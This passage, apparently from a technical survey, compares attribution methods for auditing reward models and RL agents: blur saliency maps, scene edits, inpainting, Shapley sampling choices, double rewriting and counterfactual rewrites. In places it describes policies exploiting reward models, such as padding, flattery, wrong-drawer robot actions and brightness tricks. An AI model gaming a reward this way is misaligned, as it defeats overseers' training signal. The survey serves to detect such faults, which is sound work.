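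A wider blur hides larger objects. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ leaves a single bright pixel with about $1/(2\pi\sigma^2)$ of its contrast, which is 1.8% at a width of 3. At the same width, the centre of a plain square 20 pixels across keeps 99.8% of its contrast. At a width of 10, which Fong and Vedaldi used on photographs, it keeps 47%. A map made with a width of 3 can reveal balls and digits but could easily miss a large smooth object, so the Atari maps are not evidence that no such object mattered.

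*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that image generators can exploit reward models through brightness, contrast and saturation. Blurring a small region doesn't change its average brightness, so an attribution map made this way might show nothing unusual even if the reward model mainly favours bright pictures.

Blur can itself be a fault. *VisionReward* (2024) scores images with a list of questions, one of which asks whether the image avoids being blurry. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026), which makes altered copies of images that people preferred, groups blur with pixelation and JPEG compression as a reduction in fidelity. If a reward model penalises blur, blurring a patch of unimportant grass will lower the score, and the map will show the grass as contributing to the score because it was sharp.

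### Saliency maps tested by changing the game

The Seaquest map predicted what would happen when the score disappeared, but maps of game-playing agents have done less well in similar tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps. Forty were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

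Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses with a version of the Atari games that lets experimenters change the game's state, not just its pixels. They made blur maps and two other kinds of map.

One hypothesis was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, gaps that let the ball get behind the wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting depended on the tunnel's position. The tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

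In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected how much reward the agent earned, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. Across the interventions, changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). Atrey and colleagues also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, but moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference to their saliency.

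These results cast more doubt on how people interpret the maps than on the maps themselves. If an agent responds only to tunnels on the right, a map that highlights only those tunnels is correct, but the claim that the agent "aims at tunnels" is wrong. Likewise, an agent that relies on the score may rely on it just as much when the number is false. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring rather than explaining, which is how Michaud and colleagues used them. The habit Atrey and colleagues criticised has persisted. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that studies typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

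There is also evidence that blurring does not avoid the problem of choosing a replacement value. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, started with a completely hidden frame and uncovered its pixels in the order each map ranked them. With a good map, the agent's output should recover quickly. When they hid the Pac-Man frame with black, maps made with black squares scored 3.08 for the agent's value estimate, blur maps scored 0.66, and a random order scored 0.53. When they hid it with random colours, the black-square maps scored 0.54 and the blur maps 0.75, both below the random order's 0.85. The scores varied widely between frames, and the two methods calculate importance differently, so blur alone may not explain the gap. Still, contrary to Huber and colleagues' expectation, blur did not depend less on the kind of replacement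 used in the test.

### Editing the scene instead of the pixels

Recent work on reward models for robots and images relies more on edits that change one meaningful thing. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Robometer, which scores videos of robots. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and recorded 512 attempts. Successful attempts averaged a reward of 0.64, and attempts that opened the upper drawer instead averaged 0.61, far above the overall average of 0.32.

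To find out what produced the 0.61, they copied the simulator's state after each attempt, returned every object the instruction had not named to its starting position, and rendered the pictures again. The average reward for the wrong-drawer attempts fell to 0.19, while the average for successful attempts stayed at 0.61. Moving the wrong drawer therefore accounted for 0.42 of the reward. The baseline in this ablation is the same scene with one movement undone. Blurring the upper drawer could have shown that the drawer affects the score, but not that opening it raises the score.

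Scores of the edited pictures also worked as a training reward. Training on Robometer's ordinary scores raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, while training on the edited pictures' scores raised them by 14.1 and 1.9 points. On a real robot, policies trained in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials with the ordinary reward and 10.8% with the edited one. Rendering the scene a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the edit. The method needs a simulator or some other way to put objects back. A cruder rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moves, failed because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

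A photograph has no simulator state to edit, so researchers alter the image with a generative model. This lets them test attributes such as attractiveness, which blurring a patch can't isolate because they have no single location in the image. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) changed 40 facial attributes in 100 portraits, one at a time and at four strengths each, to make 16,000 images. They scored these with five reward models trained on human preferences. For four of the five, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68.

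It is hard to know whether an edit changed only the intended attribute. The attractiveness edit may also make a face look younger, and youth had a correlation of 0.56 with one model's scores. Atrey and colleagues call an edit with such side effects a "fat-hand" intervention. Some edits might also simply produce cleaner images, so Mannering and colleagues checked one of the models on unedited photographs from two datasets, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both. This rules out editing artefacts, but not differences in lighting or make-up between the people photographed. Their most convincing result came from using one of the reward models to steer an image generator that had been asked for an unattractive face. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

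Other researchers build edits into the training of the reward model. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) edit frames from successful robot attempts and specify how much each edit should change the score. Changing the background or adding an irrelevant object should have no effect, while showing an empty grasp or the wrong object should lower the score. For a frame halfway through a task, the target change, on a scale from −100 to 100, is 0 for a background edit and −67 for an edit that turns the frame into a failure. An auditor could also write down the expected effect of each edit before making it, which leaves less room for interpretation afterwards. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people rearrange the robot's surroundings, and these edits help the system separate features that otherwise always occur together.

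### Inpainting as a replacement for blur

Inpainting automates the removal of an object from an image. Someone marks a region, and a generative model fills it with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting instead of deletion or blur so that the altered image stays closer to the classifier's training images.

Sarpong and Commey describe the ideal that inpainting approximates. Instead of one replacement for a region $p$, the method averages over everything that could be there, given the rest of the picture:

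$$\phi_p = R(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[R(x'_p,\, x_{\text{rest}}) \,\big|\, x_{\text{rest}}\big].$$

A single inpainted image is one sample from that average. Inpainting requires a second model of what pictures normally look like, and that model's mistakes become part of the explanation.

Some of those mistakes are easy to see. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes vehicles and other objects from road scenes to test driving models. Its removal tool also erases shadows, reflections and glare, but the paper still discards images in which traces remain, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail light. The 2025 study found that when the generator had to fill more than half of an image, it often added another object. A reward model that scores image quality may also respond to flaws in the inpainting rather than to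 the missing object, which is presumably why *Seeing Through Preferences* counts inpainting, like blur, as a loss of fidelity.

A perfect inpainting model could also hide the fault that Michaud and colleagues found. In every ordinary frame of their gridworld, a goal is visible unless the agent is standing on it. If someone masked the corner containing the goal, the frame would still show the agent and the empty opposite corner, so the only plausible fill would be the goal itself. The reward would not change, so the goal would get no credit. The edit that exposed the fault worked because it produced an image that never occurs in the game.

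## Baselines sampled from data

An explainer can fill in a missing feature many times with values from real examples and average the results, whereas an inpainting model fills a gap in a picture with one plausible guess. Sampling this way treats the feature as unknown, while a fixed baseline gives it a value that is supposed to mean "nothing". Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know a patient's blood sugar assumes that it lies somewhere in the range other patients have, not that it is zero.

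Averaging also mostly avoids a problem with fixed baselines, which give no credit to a feature that matches the baseline. A blood sugar of zero or a black robot gripper gets credit as long as most of the real examples have a different value there.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients extends integrated gradients to a distribution of baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* credits the method to Erion and colleagues. With $D$ for the distribution,

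$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial R\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The method draws a baseline $x'$ from $D$ and picks a random point on the path from $x'$ to the input $x$. It computes the gradient of the reward at that point and multiplies it elementwise by $x - x'$. Averaging the results over many draws gives the credits, which add up to $R(x) - \mathbb{E}[R(x')]$, the input's reward minus the average reward over $D$.

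If $D$ contains only one input, the formula becomes ordinary integrated gradients. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing a distribution, and the article raises the question of whether this merely postpones the problem. For classifiers, it suggests sampling baselines from the training data, since supervised learning already assumes that future inputs will resemble that data. That assumption is weaker for reward models, because training a policy on the reward changes the replies that the reward model scores.

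### Which distribution to sample from

The effect of the distribution is easiest to see in a linear reward, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the credit in this case as

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average in the distribution. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point when a reply cites a source, and someone wants to explain the score of a reply that does. With invented but plausible figures for how often other replies cite sources, the credit could be almost anything between 0 and 1:

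| Replies to compare with | Share that cite a source | Credit for the citation |
|---|---|---|
| All training responses | 20% | 0.80 |
| Responses to the same prompt | 60% | 0.40 |
| Human-written responses | 10% | 0.90 |
| Replies from the current policy | 95% | 0.05 |

Using all training responses as the baseline is convenient, but it mixes prompts. The Bradley–Terry fit uses only score differences within a prompt, so each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If the baseline includes other prompts with their replies, these constants become part of the total to explain. If it keeps the original prompt and uses only the replies from other prompts, nearly all of those replies will be off topic, and most of the credit will go to whatever makes the original reply relevant.

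Responses to the same prompt avoid both problems and match the comparisons the reward model was trained on, but getting enough of them is difficult. A preference dataset may hold only two responses per prompt. An auditor who wants more has to choose a model to generate them, and that model's tendencies then shape the baseline.

A baseline of human-written responses doesn't change as the policy trains, so it can be used to compare training runs. Under this baseline, anything that chatbots do and people rarely do, such as putting a short answer under several headings, gets a lot of credit. This helps an auditor who wants to know why machine-written replies score higher than human ones, but it is less useful for explaining why one machine-written reply scored higher than another.

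For a robot or a game-playing agent, the natural baseline distribution is over the states that some policy visits. A skilled robot that never drops a can gets no credit for holding it, as with the policy that always flatters.

Common features also get less credit than rare ones with the same weight. If the reward model adds 1 point for a citation and 1 for politeness, and 20% of replies cite sources while 90% are polite, then in a reply with both, the citation gets 0.8 points of credit and politeness gets 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation of symmetry, the axiom that features with the same role should get the same credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think the unequal credit makes sense, because the feature farther from its average moves the output farther from the average.

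If a reward isn't linear, the total to divide among the features can depend on which features occur together as well as how often each one occurs. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product $x_1 x_2$, with each feature equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5 if the two features always occur together and 0.25 if they are independent. For an input of (1, 1), the output is 1, so the total to divide is 0.5 if they always occur together and 0.75 if they are independent.

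### Marginal and conditional sampling

When features occur together, an explainer also has to decide whether the sampled values should fit the features that stay. Marginal sampling takes the missing features from a random example and ignores the ones that were kept. Conditional sampling uses only values that go with the ones that were kept. If $x_S$ stands for the features kept, the corresponding rewards are

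$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Researchers also call the two methods interventional and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold, where the manifold is the region of inputs that actually occur. Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that the two methods give the same results only when the features are independent.

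Janzing and colleagues show the difference with an abstract example that is easy to adapt to rewards. Suppose a reward model scores responses only by length, giving 1 to a long response and 0 to a short one. In the data, half the responses are long with citations and half are short without them. The response to explain is long and has citations.

| Features kept | Average reward, marginal | Average reward, conditional |
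|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length only | 1 | 1 |
| Citations only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when citations alone are kept. Marginal sampling pairs the citations with a random length, so the average stays at 0.5. Conditional sampling draws the length from responses with citations, which are all long, so the average rises to 1. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for length and 0 for citations under marginal sampling, and 0.25 for each under conditional sampling.

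### Faithfulness to the model

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with a causal argument. They distinguish an object's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Length and citations may be linked in the world, but the model's output depends only on the numbers entered, and anyone can enter a different length without changing the citations. They conclude that an explanation should show what happens when someone sets some inputs and lets the others vary as they usually do. Marginal sampling shows this without requiring knowledge of how the real features affect each other.

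With conditional sampling, a feature can get credit even if the model never uses it. Chen and colleagues found this in a model that predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the others received less, although the model had no access to it.

Conditional credits can also have the wrong sign. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and Najmi, a reward model gives 100 points for a correct answer and 1 for a citation. A third of replies are correct with a citation, a third are correct without one, and a third are wrong with one. For a correct reply with a citation, conditional sampling gives the citation about −7.9. For a correct reply without one, it gives the lack of a citation about +16.1. An auditor would conclude that the reward model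 penalises citations, although it rewards them. The negative credit comes from the data, where replies with citations are more often wrong. Marginal sampling gives +0.33 for the citation and −0.67 for its absence.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional sampling works poorly when data is sparse. It needs other examples that share the kept features, and continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If every value in an input is unique, keeping any one of them leaves only that input to average over, so every feature gets the same credit regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset of 442 diabetes patients would be enough to cause this. Counting near matches helps, but the credits then depend on how close a match must be. The numerical vectors that represent text would have the same problem.

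### Faithfulness to the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that marginal sampling combines parts of different examples into inputs that never occur. In the length example, marginal sampling makes the reward model score short responses with citations, and nothing in training determined what scores they should get.

Their clearest evidence comes from testing an outlier detector. They generated data in which 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value. In 1% of cases, the first five readings contradicted the others. The detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give the five largest credits to those five readings. With marginal sampling, about a quarter of explanations failed this test when there was little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level, because splicing readings from different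 cases created new outliers. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Marginal sampling would probably cause similar errors with a reward model that penalises self-contradiction, because sentences from two different replies often contradict each other.

Frye and colleagues also showed that marginal sampling can hide a bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. Marginal sampling gave sex a credit of zero in the second version, although the two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. Conditional sampling produced similar explanations for both versions.

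This consistency is a drawback when auditing a reward. Suppose a second reward model's score depends only on citations, but matches the score of the length-only model on all the data in the length example. Conditional sampling then gives length and citations a credit of 0.25 each for both models. But a policy trained on the first model could learn to pad its replies without citing anything, while a policy trained on the second could learn to add citations to short replies. Marginal sampling distinguishes the two models because it gives a credit of 0.5 to length for the first and to citations for the second, and zero to the other feature in each case.

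Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, 2023) criticise both methods and propose intervening on features while scoring only inputs that lie on the data manifold. That protects against odd behaviour off the manifold, but it couldn't separate length from citations here. The two reward models agree on both kinds of response in the data, so no method that scores only those kinds can separate the two features.

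Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the purpose. For rejected loan applicants, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with those that had the most credit. The model's estimate of the risk of default fell much faster when the credits came from marginal sampling. This follows almost directly from the formula for marginal credit in a linear model, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when a feature moves to its average. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking the genes by conditional credit found more of the 40, because conditional sampling shared credit with correlated genes that the model had mostly ignored.

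Auditing a reward before training a policy on it is more like the loan case, because the policy will change whatever raises the score, whether or not the features used to occur together. Conditional sampling is useful for a different check. Even if a reward model never receives a writer's dialect, conditional credits for dialect can reveal that it responds to spellings associated with that dialect. Chen and colleagues point out that a plain analysis of correlations can reveal this too.

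### Shapley explanations of reinforcement learning agents

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek applied conditional sampling to agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended the framework in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). They divide a state into features, such as the agent's two coordinates. To remove some features, they average over the states in which the remaining features have the same values, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it.

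The framework produces three kinds of explanation, which divide different quantities:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes a given action. With features missing, it is the average of that probability over the matching states.
- **Outcome** is the return the agent actually gets. The agent acts on partial information in the state being explained and on full information everywhere else, and the explanation measures how its expected return changes.
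- **Prediction** is an estimate of the return, usually from the agent's value function. With features missing, it is the average estimate over the matching states.

Explaining a reward model's score is most like explaining a prediction, because both divide up a learned function's output without changing how the agent acts.

The main example is a car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each move subtracts 1 point from the return and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would be just as quick, but turning right at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip. At each junction, the sign's direction and distance get equal credit because either one is enough to determine where the car is.

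| Junction | Credit for the turn taken | Credit for the outcome | Credit for the predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

The first sign affects which way the car turns but not how well the car does. It also lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the car is still far from its destination. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time and get an average return of 4 instead of 9. The two features share that difference of 5.

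These equal shares depend on conditional sampling. If the car follows only the arrow and turns at random when the arrow is missing, direction gets 0.5 for the turn and distance gets 0. Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditional sampling. They argue that neural networks tend to use every input at least a little, so features with no effect are rare. They also argue that a policy's response to an impossible sign, such as "right, 2 miles", has no clear meaning.

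Other examples also show that reading a prediction as an explanation of success is misleading. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the vertical coordinate gets −0.5 for the predicted return from one starting square, although knowing that coordinate changes neither the agent's move nor its return. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit for it. The outcome explanation gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which show the agent where it must block.

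Credit for the outcome and credit for the predicted return can have opposite signs. In a two-letter version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets positive credit for the outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. It gets negative credit for the predicted return because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

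More information can also make the agent do worse. In another grid, the agent should go east from one square and north from all the others. In a square next to that one, knowing only the vertical coordinate makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake, so that coordinate gets negative credit for the outcome.

People can easily explain such numbers after the fact, even when the numbers are wrong. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues gave a detailed reason why a taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. Their explanation had seemed to work because it covered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

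### The cost in samples

Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients because it must average over baselines as well as points on the path. Exact Shapley values require far more computation. A reply of ten sentences has 1,024 subsets of sentences to score, so comparing it with 100 other replies by marginal sampling would take about 100,000 runs of the reward model.

Conditional sampling also requires an estimate of which feature values occur together. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model to supply the missing features or a second network to predict the average output directly. Errors in this extra model carry over into the explanation.

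For agents, the computation needed for an exact explanation grows with $2^n$ times the number of states, where $n$ is the number of features. Beechey and colleagues describe their largest example, Minesweeper on a grid of 16 squares, as near the limit for exact calculation. It has about 175,000 states, so one explanation requires roughly 11 billion terms if each is calculated separately. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead trains a network to predict the credits for every state. The network can keep learning as the policy changes, whereas ordinary sampling has to start again each time.

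### Disagreement hidden by the average

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per hundred words and nothing else, and the reply to explain has 200 words. Half the comparison replies have 100 words and half have 300. Length gets +1 against the short replies and −1 against the long ones, so its average credit is zero, even though length alone determines the score. The zero correctly explains why the reply scored no better than average, but an auditor could easily take it to mean that length doesn't affect the reward.

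Averaging the credits again, over many inputs, can make this worse. Beechey and colleagues proved that a feature's credit for behaviour or prediction always averages to zero over the states a policy visits. In the road-sign example, the credits for predicted return are −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second. They cancel out because they measure departures from the policy's own average.

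An auditor using marginal sampling can avoid the first problem by keeping the credits from each comparison and looking at their spread, or by reporting the short and long replies separately. Averaging the absolute values of the credits avoids the second problem, but the average no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the reward.

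## Rewritten responses and alternative trajectories

Other replies from a dataset differ from the reply under study in many ways. If a friendly reply scores higher than a hundred others, the reason may be its tone, length, accuracy or spelling. Comparing it with the same reply rewritten in an unfriendly tone tests the effect of tone more directly. The rewrite is also a complete, readable response of the kind the reward model learned to score, whereas deleting the friendly words might leave broken sentences. Like the edits to attractiveness in portraits, rewriting also works for properties with no single location, such as helpfulness.

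A careful test needs thousands of rewritten replies, so researchers use language models to write them. But the models also change things researchers told them to leave alone.

### From group averages to single changes

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, start from the obvious way to measure a property's effect, which is to sort existing responses by whether they have the property $W$ and subtract the average rewards:

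$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \bar R_{W=1} - \bar R_{W=0}.$$

The difference in average reward between two groups of responses includes the effects of everything else that differs between them. Suppose 60% of negative film reviews contain typos but only 20% of positive ones do. A reward model that gives 1 point for clean spelling and ignores sentiment will score the positive reviews 0.8 on average and the negative ones 0.4. The difference of 0.4 looks like a preference for positive reviews, and collecting more reviews won't remove it.

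What an auditor wants is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical trials:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are responses to it that differ only in that $Y(1)$ has the property. A dataset contains at most one member of each pair, so someone has to write the other.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite responses, with instructions such as to make a response negative and "change *nothing* else", but GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos too. To correct for this, they had the model rewrite its own rewrite back to the original sentiment, then compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

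Suppose positive sentiment is worth 2 points and having no typos is worth 1, and the original is a positive review full of typos.

| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Positive | Yes | 2 |
| Rewrite | Negative | No | 1 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Positive | No | 3 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives sentiment an effect of 2 − 1 = 1, which is too small because the negative version gained a point for spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives 3 − 1 = 2, the true value. In general, with $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the property to $w$, the estimate for a response that has the property is

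$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

If the original is a negative review with typos, it scores 0 and its positive rewrite scores 3, so a single rewrite gives an effect of 3, which is too large. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds, the two errors would cancel out. Single rewrites therefore distort the overall average most when typos are more common in one kind of review, or when there are more reviews of one kind.

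Reber and colleagues proved that double rewriting gives the right answer on average, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses, under two assumptions:

- The unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when making a review positive as when making it negative.
- The reward for the features that change unintentionally simply adds to the reward for everything else.

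The proof uses $\xi$ to stand for those features. By the second assumption, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on $\xi$ and a part that doesn't. By the first assumption, the $\xi$ part has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels in the subtraction.

The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose typos weaken the effect of a positive tone, so that it adds 2 points in clean text but only 1 in text full of typos. For a review full of typos, double rewriting would still estimate the effect as 2, which is correct only for clean text. Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that the method can work, not that it always does.

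### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed a property that should have no effect on the reward. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that do. They then scored the reviews with FsfairX, a public reward model. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the rewrite of that rewrite. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the penalty estimated from group averages or single rewrites grew as typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

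Another test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond to length very little. As the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones, the difference in group averages changed greatly. Single rewrites did much better here, though their estimates drifted downwards, and the estimates from double rewrites stayed constant. As the correlation between helpfulness and complexity increased, both kinds of rewrite also gave nearly constant estimates of the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive.

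These tests show that the method removes distortions the experimenters planted. They are less informative about unintended changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite, because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions.

### Length bias in real reward models

On several leading reward models, comparing group averages gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing group averages. NCSOFT, a model whose developers tried to correct FsfairX's biases, including length, improved less than the group averages implied and may also have started to penalise complexity.

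A short answer about computer drives scored 0.134 with the reward model ArmoRM, its longer rewrite scored 0.174, and that rewrite scored 0.163 when shortened again. About three-quarters of the apparent gain from length therefore remained after the extra length was removed. Over the eight randomly sampled answers that Reber and colleagues print for length, the average estimated effect falls from 0.019 with single rewrites to 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern fits a rewriter that polishes every answer it rewrites.

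*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also used double rewriting and found only a moderate preference for length. Reward models favoured the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs, but a version with lists in 89.5%. The study also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each property. Double rewriting alone cannot replace these judgments, because an effect on the reward is not necessarily a fault. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with over 50% for jargon and vagueness.

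### Removing a property and adding it

For a response and its perfect counterpart, adding a property and removing it change the reward by the same amount in opposite directions. The average effects of adding and removing the property can still differ, because responses that have it may be unlike those that lack it.

Under the reward $R = 2c + a + ca$, which scored replies for correctness ($c$) and flattery ($a$), flattery is worth 2 points in a correct reply and 1 in a wrong one. Suppose 80% of the flattering replies in a dataset are correct but only 40% of the plain ones are. Removing flattery from the flattering replies lowers their reward by 1.8 points on average, and adding it to the plain ones raises theirs by 1.4. Statisticians call these the average effects on the treated and on the untreated. The overall average effect is the mean of the two, weighted by the number of replies in each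 group.

Reber and colleagues found that the effect of adding an attribute can differ substantially from the effect of removing it in real reward models, and they recommend choosing between them according to the question. An auditor who worries that a plain-spoken policy will learn to flatter should look at the effect of adding flattery. The effect of removing it is more relevant to explaining why existing flattering replies score well.

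### Counterfactual trajectories

An average over thousands of pairs does not explain why one particular case got its reward. For a robot or a game-playing agent, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, proposed showing people two short trajectories that start in the same state but follow different actions, along with the average reward of each. In their example, a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, so a viewer might guess that the reward function penalises swerving. They preferred trajectories to edited single states because some behaviour takes several steps, and because an edited state may be unreachable by any sequence of actions.

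Almost any state offers many alternative trajectories, so Wehner and colleagues score each candidate explanation on six criteria:

- Validity is the size of the difference between the two rewards.
- Proximity is how similar the two trajectories are in positions, actions and surrounding objects.
- Diversity is how much the explanation differs from those already shown.
- State importance is high if the policy strongly favours some actions over others in the starting state.
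- Realisticness is how much more reward the alternative gets than the original.
- Sparsity favours short trajectories.

The measure of realisticness is debatable because a trajectory can score well even if a policy trained on the reward would never produce it. The measure relies on the assumption that such a policy would probably produce high-scoring behaviour.

Two methods search for good explanations. The first adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many action sequences and explores the promising ones more. The second makes a few deviations from the original trajectory and then lets the policy continue. Tree search found better explanations on the weighted criteria, averaging 1.44, compared with 1.32 for the deviation method and 1.10 for random trajectories. It took about 15 seconds per explanation, while the deviation method took about 5.

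Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a grid representing a burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They had learned the reward function from 1,000 demonstrations. In place of human viewers, they trained a small neural network on 800 explanations, describing each trajectory with 46 handcrafted features such as the average distance to an object. The network then predicted the rewards of trajectories it had not seen. It predicted best when trained on explanations from the tree search and much worse when trained on random ones. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, so a straight-line fit to the predictions would account for at most about 36% of the variation in reward.

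Of the six criteria, validity was the most closely associated with better predictions. This may be because a network learns more from large differences, and Wehner and colleagues caution that people might need something else, such as shorter examples. They studied one reward function in one environment, without human participants. Their method also requires an environment that can be reset to an earlier state.

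*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a narrower definition: the alternative must start in the same state and earn a higher return, with the smallest possible change in the actions. In an example about insulin doses over an hour, a slightly different series of doses raises the return from 12.8 to 13.7. This shows how a patient's treatment could have been better. To find out what a reward model penalises, an auditor would also want alternatives that earn less.

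### Rewrites that reverse a preference

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a reward model preferred one reply to another. They chose 15 properties, including correctness, clarity and harmlessness. For each one, GPT-4o finds the relevant words, then makes the preferred reply worse or the rejected reply better on that property, changing as little else as possible. A rewrite that reverses the model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

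Jiang and colleagues could reverse the reward model's choice by rewriting either reply alone in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness, and 33% of those in a dataset of much longer replies. Two other methods, which did not target particular properties, did so in at most 26%. For the long replies, worsening the preferred one reversed the choice in 83% of comparisons, while improving the rejected one did so in only 39%, so they report the two directions separately.

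One example is a request for help betting on dog fights. The reward model preferred a reply that avoided the question, and rewrites that discussed dog fights scored much lower, as they should. But the reward rose when GPT-4o made the preferred reply disrespectful or added false information to it. Adding details about how to pick a winning dog also raised the rejected reply's score, in one case above that of the preferred reply.

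In another example, two reward models preferred a reply that refused to reveal the owner of a phone number. One model reversed its preference when a rewrite made the refusal less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The other, whose training data included comparisons about harmlessness, did not. Both models made the same choice between the original replies, so only the rewrites revealed this difference.

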